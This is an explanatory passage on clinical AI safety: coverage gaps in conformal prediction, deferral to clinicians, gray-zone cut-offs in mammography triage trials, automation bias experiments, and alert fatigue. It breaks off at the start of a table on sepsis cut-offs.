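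### A good average over a badly served group

The share of lists that contain the truth is called coverage. An overall coverage of 95% is compatible with results like these invented ones:

| Patients | Number | True answer in the list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 900 | 873 | 97% |
| 80 or over | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

In the worst case, all 50 misses would be among the older patients, and coverage would be 50% for them but still 95% overall.

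Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for gaps in coverage between patient groups in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease, where conformal prediction puts a band around each predicted measurement. With a 95% target, using the same band width for everybody covered 87.5% of follow-up visits by the patients with the most severe dementia. The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately, but this reduced coverage in that group to 72.5% because there were too few patients to calibrate on. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration patients in a group. With 10, even a band as wide as the largest error among them covers a new patient only about 91% of the time.

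Zhong and colleagues brought the group back to 95% by pooling data across repeated splits, but this widened the bands. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found a similar trade-off in hospital records, where methods that adapt to each patient's neighbourhood sometimes helped subgroups but often produced much longer lists.

Selective prediction is better suited than conformal prediction to deciding which cases to hand to a clinician, because it targets the accuracy of the cases the software keeps. Conformal prediction can be turned into a deferral rule by having the software act when the list has one entry and call a clinician when it has more, but Mehrtens and colleagues argue that this is a misuse. For a test with two possible answers, "cancer" and "no cancer", the method could reach 90% coverage by listing both answers for 90% of patients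 and only the wrong answer for the other 10%. The software would then be wrong in every case on which it acted. Real models don't behave this badly, and shorter lists are usually more accurate, but the coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that they are.

### Learning to defer

An uncertain model is not always a reason to call someone. If the model has a 20% chance of being wrong about an image and the available doctor has a 30% chance, deferral makes things worse. Learning to defer takes this into account by training a second model, the rejector, on records of how both the first model and clinicians performed. In its simplest form, the rejector sends a case to the clinician when

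P(clinician wrong) + cost of asking < P(model wrong)

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. According to the paper, earlier research had mostly used simulated doctors. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI 92.3%. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than the AI alone, at 92.0%. When the system could also choose a radiologist who saw the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a human.

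The rejector did just as well when given only the name of the finding, without the image. It had in effect learned a table of which reader to trust for each of 14 findings, which a hospital could print on one page. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader, so the table may not suit any particular radiologist.

### Two cut-offs and a gray zone

In the Safety-Aware ROC method of Kim and colleagues, clinicians first set a minimum positive predictive value for ruling disease in and a minimum negative predictive value for ruling it out. The software then tries every score in a local dataset as a cut-off. It keeps the lowest cut-off above which the positive predictive value meets its target and the highest cut-off below which the negative predictive value meets its target. The software may act alone on cases that score above the first cut-off (the rule-in zone)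 or below the second (the rule-out zone). Cases that score between them are in the gray zone and go to a radiologist.

Ten invented mammograms show the procedure. Sorted from the lowest score to the highest, with B for benign and C for cancer, they run

B B B C B B C B C C

If both targets are 100%, the rule-out zone holds the first three cases, the rule-in zone holds the last two, and the gray zone holds the five in the middle. Lowering the targets to 80% for ruling out and 75% for ruling in empties the gray zone, because five of the first six cases are benign and three of the last four are cancers. However, the lower targets also rule out cancer in one of the four women who have it.

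Kim and colleagues summarise the cost of indecision as the Gray Zone Area:

Gray Zone Area = (share of benign cases not ruled out) × (share of cancers not ruled in)

With targets of 100%, the area is 3/6 × 2/4 = 0.25, although half of the cases need a human reader. The area is useful for comparing tools, but a manager planning staffing needs the percentage of gray cases, which Kim and colleagues also report. A hospital can also set that percentage and one of the reliability targets in advance, then calculate what the other target can be.

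Each target is an average over its whole zone, which is a weakness because errors can cluster near the cut-off. Suppose the rule-out zone holds 1,000 women, and all 10 missed cancers are among the 100 whose scores are closest to the cut-off. The negative predictive value is 99%, as required, but one in ten of those 100 women has cancer.

In the test of two mammography tools, the tool with the lower AUROC performed better only near the strictest setting, where it ruled out 290 of the 1,000 cases and the other tool ruled out 167 (95% confidence interval for the difference: 87 to 150 cases). With targets below 95%, the gray zone of the tool with the higher AUROC shrank faster.

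Kim and colleagues also checked how the original radiologists had read the same mammograms. In the rule-in zone at the 100% setting, radiologists were right more than 98% of the time. Both they and the software were less accurate in the gray zone. Radiologists were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they flagged many benign cases as suspicious. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the software could prevent unnecessary recalls. That is plausible, but at the 100% setting every case in the rule-out zone is benign, so radiologists could only err there by raising a false alarm. How often such false alarms happen in ordinary screening depends on how typical these 600 benign cases were.

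### How safe is 100%?

A record of no errors does not mean an error rate of zero. If the true error rate among ruled-out cases is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is about 1.0% for 290 cases and about 1.8% for 167. A hospital would need about 3,000 ruled-out cases without an error to lower it to 0.1%.

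The formula assumes that somebody fixed the cut-off before looking at the results. Here the method set the cut-off at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, so the number of cancers below it had to be zero, however good or bad the tool was. A single odd-looking cancer among the 400 in the dataset also determined how many women each tool could rule out.

The ranking argument gives a fairer estimate. A new cancer of the same kind has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below the lowest of 400 earlier ones, so the software would dismiss about one cancer on average in a new dataset of the same size. With 95% confidence, it would dismiss no more than about 3 in 400. Looser targets also lead to optimistic estimates, though less obviously. When software searches hundreds of possible cut-offs for the furthest one that still reaches 95% reliability, it tends to pick one that did well partly by chance, and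 that cut-off is likely to fall short in the next sample. The usual solution is to choose the cut-offs on one set of patients and measure their reliability on another.

Prevalence matters even more. Cancer was present in 40% of the test cases, but in a screening programme it affects fewer than 1% of women. A rule-in cut-off that catches half of the cancers might have a positive predictive value of 95% in the test data. If 6 in every 1,000 women had cancer, and scores within the sick and healthy groups were distributed as before, that value would be about 15%, so software acting alone would be wrong about roughly six of every seven women it flagged.

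The apparent advantage of ruling out at low prevalence is partly an illusion, because a woman who has cancer is just as likely to be dismissed as she would be at high prevalence. If the lower-AUROC tool dismisses 3 in 400 cancers, missed cancers make up 1% of its rule-out zone in the test data and about 0.01% in a screening programme.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They simulated prevalences from 1% to 40%, but say simulation cannot replace real-world validation. They also warn that the strictest cut-offs rest on very few cases, and that the confidence intervals may not fully reflect this. Nobody has tested prospectively how radiologists behave when software labels a case safe, and some may rely on the label too much.

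### Trials in breast screening

The idea of two cut-offs is older than the Safety-Aware ROC method. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish study from 2020 that simulated having no radiologist read low-scoring mammograms, and giving women with high-scoring mammograms extra tests even after radiologists had found nothing. Prospective trials have since tested parts of this approach.

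The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, comes closest to a true rule-out zone. Software scored the mammograms of 31,301 women from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Two other readings without AI served as the comparison for every woman. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the results:

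| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Recalls rose too much to meet the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. Standard reading missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found, and the AI strategy missed 24 that standard reading found. Eleven of those 24 were in the 19,917 mammograms that no radiologist read under the AI strategy, or about one per 1,800 unread mammograms and 4% of the 252 known cancers.

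*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the AI and 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy. Neither number includes cancers that both strategies missed. The trial could not assess interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, because every woman had both kinds of reading.

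Regulators have not approved this use either. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers leaving mammograms unread. The trial's investigators, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, want automated image-quality checks and continuous surveillance in place first.

The Swedish MASAI trial was more cautious and provides stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, while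 detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Interval cancers were no more frequent with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 under standard reading). The software also helped radiologists read the mammograms, so the trial does not isolate the effect of triage. But it shows that a programme can substantially reduce human checking without a rise in interval cancers, provided that a radiologist reads every mammogram.

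Cut-offs like these apply only to the software version they were set for. In Norwegian data, a newer version of the same product gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older version. If a hospital updates the software but keeps its old rule, that rule will sort cases differently.

### What deferral costs

The 64% saving in AITIC was in the number of readings, and the readings that remained were harder than average. Among women whose mammograms reached a radiologist under the AI strategy, there were about 21 known cancers per 1,000, compared with 8 per 1,000 among all women. Roughly 15% of the women in this group were recalled, three times the usual share. Each reading probably took longer, so radiologists' hours may have fallen by less than 64%.

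A higher share of diseased cases can also lead readers to flag more images as abnormal. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites evidence of this effect and calls for studies in which radiologists read at different rule-out cut-offs. The gray-zone results also indicate that the deferred cases are ones people find difficult too, so radiologists are a weaker fallback than their average accuracy suggests.

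Telling clinicians that the software is deferring can itself do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians in an online survey how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, using details of real cases. A model estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

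| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians omitted needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had been required to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. In respiratory failure, undertreatment is often more dangerous than overtreatment. Omissions rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 among the others. Experience may help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians.

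Most evaluations of deferral cannot detect this effect, because they combine a model's outputs with readings that clinicians made earlier. The 97.5% accuracy on chest X-rays comes from such an evaluation. It assumes that radiologists read deferred cases exactly as they did before, which the survey gives reason to doubt.

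## The clinician as a safeguard, and automation bias

Most safety envelopes rely on a clinician to reject any unsafe advice that the software does not block or withhold. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, when other evidence should have led to a different decision. It can cause errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Under-reliance is the opposite problem, in which a clinician rejects correct advice. A test of clinicians as a safeguard has to measure under-reliance too, because a clinician who rejected every recommendation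 would also reject every unsafe one.

### Telling automation bias from ordinary error

People also make mistakes without software, so an experiment on automation bias needs a condition without it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students near the end of their training to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The software showed no alerts for three patients, flagged the dangerous drug for another three, and for the last three missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could look up any drug in a standard reference from the same system.

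| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drug missed (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Safe drug withheld (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students missed the dangerous drug half the time without any software, so only about 29 of the 78 percentage points can be due to automation bias. The true figure may be slightly lower, since the false alarm about another drug could have distracted them. For commission errors, the excess over the rate without software was 57 points.

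Some of this deference may not depend on whether clinicians think the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice lowered clinicians' accuracy whether or not it had that label.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Each physician answers before seeing the tool's advice. The researchers then count how often physicians switch to the tool's answer when only the tool is right, and how often they keep their own when only they are right. Both rates should be close to 100%.

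### The Imperial College simulation

Clinicians handled unsafe AI advice well in a simulation at Imperial College London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation on a screen, and could then revise the doses. They then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

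The researchers had invented the six recommendations, using the format of systems like the AI Clinician. Two were unsafe, with an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. The first of the six was always safe, to establish some trust.

According to the paper's abstract, clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but these figures are not directly comparable. Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations. The 92% also includes cases in which they didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to its rejection. The 29% excludes such requests, although physicians made them in 36% of the safe cases. The like-for-like comparison is therefore 83% with 29%. Physicians neither stopped nor sought help with about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

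Physicians who stop a recommendation may still be influenced by it, and a yes-or-no measure of rejection doesn't capture this effect. On average, their own noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what physicians would normally give, so physicians' doses could shift further toward them.

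Junior and senior physicians stopped unsafe advice at similar rates, but juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and seniors 28%. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both juniors, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had been about to stop.

Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe (an average of 960 fixations, against 700), but they did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often. They apparently noticed that a dose was wrong but did not try to find out why.

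In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) examined whether explanations helped these 19 physicians. The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the model rated its choice than the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the most influential inputs, and the most influential training cases. Physicians fixated on an explanation 94 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to tell whether this difference was real. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at them.

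However, this was a poor test of explanations. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and the unsafe advice, so they could not have exposed the error. Doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the labels, so a few of the unsafe recommendations that physicians let through may reflect honest disagreement about treatment.

### Experiments in which wrong advice did harm

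Radiologists did much worse in the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong; very experienced readers did so 82% and 46% of the time. The experiment had no condition without AI (Diagnostic Imaging), so the drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the correct suggestions helped at all, the harm alone must be smaller than the drop.

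A smaller study of brain scans did include unaided readings. According to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%, though each experience group had only 30 readings per condition.

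Errors of omission affect clinicians' gaze differently from the visible errors in the Imperial simulation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A missing mark doesn't attract attention the way an absurd dose on a screen does. The Imperial simulation tested only visible advice, so its results provide little evidence about tools whose main danger is failing to alert, such as a sepsis score.

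*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial in which some physicians would receive AI advice containing subtle but clinically significant errors. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

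The effect on the cases with errors was probably larger. If the three sound cases were unaffected, physicians lost about 28 points on the other three, even though only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. But the comparison group received correct advice, so the trial cannot establish whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated study, did make that comparison, with 223 health professionals. It reports that correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

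The balance was more favourable in Chanda and colleagues' own study, which tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions with a language model that displayed its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On the two measures of reliance, they switched to the model's correct answer 64% of the time and kept their own correct answer 65% of the time.

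Harm was rarer still in a randomised crossover trial in lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of these, pathologists who were right without AI adopted its error. The AI's errors were natural ones, not planted by researchers. Some of the 120 readings may have involved slides so difficult that pathologists also got them wrong without AI, and those readings could not count as harm.

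Clinicians also accept wrong advice in ordinary care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

### What could account for the differences

How obvious the errors were probably matters most. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this may have inflated how often physicians stopped them. Qazi and colleagues wanted errors that a physician could overlook.

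Checking the advice was also easier at Imperial, where physicians could compare a recommended dose with one they had just chosen. According to reviews of the field, people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. Lyell and colleagues did not find that students deferred more when given more information to sift through, although every student had the same drug reference to check against.

Time pressure explains less of automation bias than expected. The Imperial physicians had no time limit, and those in the eye-tracking group averaged 5.4 minutes per patient. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had 12.5 minutes per case and still followed wrong advice. Interruptions made no difference to the students' errors. But none of these experiments reproduced a night shift with several deteriorating patients, so time pressure may still matter in practice.

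Experience protected readers of brain scans against bad AI suggestions and partly protected readers of mammograms. In the Imperial study, it made no significant difference to whether clinicians stopped bad suggestions, perhaps because the errors were obvious even to juniors. Even very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the mammograms with bad suggestions, so experience alone is not enough.

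The experiments also put clinicians on guard to different degrees. Festor and colleagues told physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively and asked whether they would stop each recommendation, which nobody asks on a real ward. Unsafe advice made up a third of recommendations at Imperial and half in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial, far more than in any tool a hospital would buy. Clinicians who meet an error once in 50 cases may be less watchful. The pathology trial is some evidence against this, because its AI was wrong only 2.3% of the time and pathologists still adopted few of its errors.

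### Safeguards that miss the same cases

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of successive safeguards. Suppose that 2% of a tool's recommendations are unsafe, or 200 in every 10,000. A shield that stops 80% of them leaves 40. If clinicians reject 92% of those, the number that reach patients is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.08 = 3.2

This estimate is right only if clinicians catch the unsafe advice that the shield misses as often as they catch unsafe advice in general. They probably don't. Extreme doses are easy for both software and people to catch, so the 40 unsafe recommendations that get past the shield will mostly look plausible. If clinicians reject only half of them, 20 in 10,000 will reach patients, about six times the estimate.

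A good test result can conceal the problem, as this invented breakdown shows:

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Obviously unsafe | Plausible but unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the tool | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Stopped by the shield | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Rejected by clinicians after the shield | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Reach patients | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If the hospital tested its clinicians without the shield, and they rejected every obvious error and half of the plausible ones, they would catch 180 of 200, or 90%. The shield alone catches 80%. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts that 4 unsafe recommendations in 10,000 will get through, when the real number is 20. The correct formula is

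P(both miss) = P(shield misses) × P(clinician misses, given that the shield missed)

The last term has to be measured on recommendations that have already passed the shield. The Imperial results cannot be used for this because unsafe advice in the simulation meant extreme doses, much as it did in the hazard scenarios for the AI Clinician. A simple rule-based shield would have stopped many of those doses before a physician saw them.

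The dermatology study is an example of how much plausibility matters. When the model was wrong and physicians judged that none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source did support it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign source quality at random, so physicians who were already inclined to agree with the model may have judged its sources generously. Still, citations are supposed to help people catch a model's errors, and these physicians resisted errors less often when the sources seemed to support them.

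Safeguards can also fail together for reasons unrelated to plausibility. A badly placed blood pressure sensor gives the shield and the physician the same wrong reading, and staff who know that a shield is running may check less carefully. Another reviewer helps most if that person uses different information, such as findings from examining the patient.

### Under-reliance and loss of skill

Clinicians also reject safe recommendations. If they turned down 29% of them, as they did at Imperial, they would reject about 2,840 safe ones in every 10,000 while stopping 37 of the 40 unsafe ones that passed the shield. In sepsis this may do little harm, since nobody knows the ideal dose and the physicians' own initial doses varied widely. But patients would often miss out on whatever benefit the tool offers.

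The loss is easier to see in diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, physicians with access scored 76%, those without scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or failed to ask the model the right questions. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

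Part of the explanation may be that tools help least where experts want help. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts often complain about systems that tell them what they already know and offer little on complicated cases.

Heavy reliance on AI may also erode the skill that makes a clinician useful as a safeguard. A 2025 colonoscopy study measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that this rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, however, using AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of skill would therefore matter mainly when the software is unavailable or wrong, which is when a safety envelope depends on the clinician.

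The colonoscopy study compared two periods. Such comparisons are open to confounding, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had heavier workloads, detection would have fallen even with no loss of skill. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test all of them without it.

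### Countermeasures and their evidence

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the advice gives them something to compare it with. Physicians did this in both the Imperial and dermatology studies, but those in the dermatology study still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model was wrong. It is unclear how much worse they would have done if they had seen the advice first. Everett and colleagues tried AI as both a first and a second opinion, and diagnosis improved either way. Deciding first may also increase under-reliance, because experts who have already made up their minds can be hard to influence, as Sivaraman and colleagues point out. Deciding first is also impractical with tools that make suggestions while a physician is still questioning the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study of such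 a tool, found signs of over-reliance.

Displays of uncertainty have the best direct evidence. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), and a later trial tested something similar. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured by the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

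The trial could not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light may also work less well in practice than it did in the trial. Other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted, but they may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green when ChatGPT is wrong.

Explanations have a weak record as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. They also cite work in which people reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. An explanation can still help a clinician who uses it to check a specific fact, but simply having one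 seems to reassure people whether or not the advice is right.

The effect of training is harder to judge, because the trial in Pakistan had no untrained group. Its physicians were still misled after 20 hours of training, but the training may have reduced the harm. A warning alone is clearly not enough, because Lyell and colleagues told their students to double-check every alert and most of them still withheld safe drugs.

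A hospital could measure the rejection rate directly by occasionally planting advice it knows to be wrong. In the insulin trial, where physicians adopted nearly every recommendation, a few planted errors could have shown whether they were checking. Ohio State University describes a related approach to testing a tool before it goes into use. Its researchers argue that people and AI together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs poorly, and they tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Labroots' *Human Performance Collapses When AI Is Wrong* (2025).

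The experiments above are evidence that planted errors can measure automation bias, but they did not test whether regular planting reduces it. The method also needs many cases. A physician who catches 9 out of 10 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 56% to almost 100%, and a department would need about 140 planted errors to measure a rate near 90% to within 5 percentage points. Planting that many is easy in archived scans. In live dosing, the software would have to reveal each planted error before anyone could act on it, and the errors would have to be plausible enough to pass the shield.

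## Alert fatigue as a limit on monitoring

A clinician can act on a warning only after noticing it, and hospital software produces many warnings that nobody reads. In the survey behind *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread. Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after exposure to many that are false or unhelpful. It limits a safety envelope because many of the envelope's monitors do nothing except tell somebody that there is a problem:

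share of cases caught = share flagged × share of those flags that someone acts on in time

If a tool flags 80% of sepsis cases and staff act on half of those flags, it catches 40% of cases.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and go ahead with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. Inpatient orders there produced more than three alerts per drug.

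Clinicians also spend very little time on each alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a US health system whose software interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month, for a total of about 71 hours, or about five seconds per alert.

An override can still be the right decision. The alert may repeat an earlier one or concern a risk the doctor has already weighed, so *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a synonym for fatigue. To tell good overrides from bad ones, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review the patient's chart. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The variation between alert types within a single hospital can be just as wide. These figures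 from their review come from six intensive care units in Boston:

| Alert type | Overridden | Reviewed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

The reviewers examined only selected kinds of alert, including just 41 dose alerts, so the two columns do not describe exactly the same cases. But general inattention does not easily explain the table. The same doctors who overrode nearly every kidney alert accepted nearly every warning about older patients, perhaps because those warnings fitted the patient better.

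Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides they examined in Boston to be appropriate. They found definite or possible drug harm after 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. The only life-threatening event followed an overridden interaction alert in a patient whose corrected QT interval was already 535 milliseconds. The patient's heart stopped, and death followed a few days later, though the reviewers could not be sure that the drugs were responsible.

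Prescribers who frequently override alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates in a group of practices affiliated with Harvard hospitals. Reviewers agreed with 68.2% of the sampled overrides of interaction alerts. Retraining these prescribers to accept more alerts would therefore mostly change decisions that were already sound.

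### Overload and repetition

Two common explanations for why clinicians pay less attention to alerts are overload, where they receive too many at once to sort the useful from the useless, and desensitisation, where they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for both in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

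The evidence favoured overload as the explanation for alert fatigue. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance.

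If the 30% drop is causal and applies at every level, adding reminders eventually reduces the total number that clinicians accept. With *n* reminders per visit, that total is proportional to *n* × 0.7ⁿ, which gives 0.70 for one reminder, 0.98 for two, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. The median in the study was 3.2 per visit, so about half of the clinicians would already have been near or past the peak of three reminders. This is only a rough guide, because the study compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders may have received less useful ones.

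The evidence on desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) found a decline among 178 physicians prompted to refer patients to a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period, but it was still between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. Prompts about research are easier to ignore than warnings about a patient's safety, so sepsis alerts may not show the same decline. Hospitals would probably gain more by removing useless alerts than by redesigning old ones to look new.

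### Choosing a cut-off when attention is limited

Suppose that 1,000 patients enter a hospital and 30 of them have or develop sepsis. The hospital can choose between two cut-offs for its sepsis score:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
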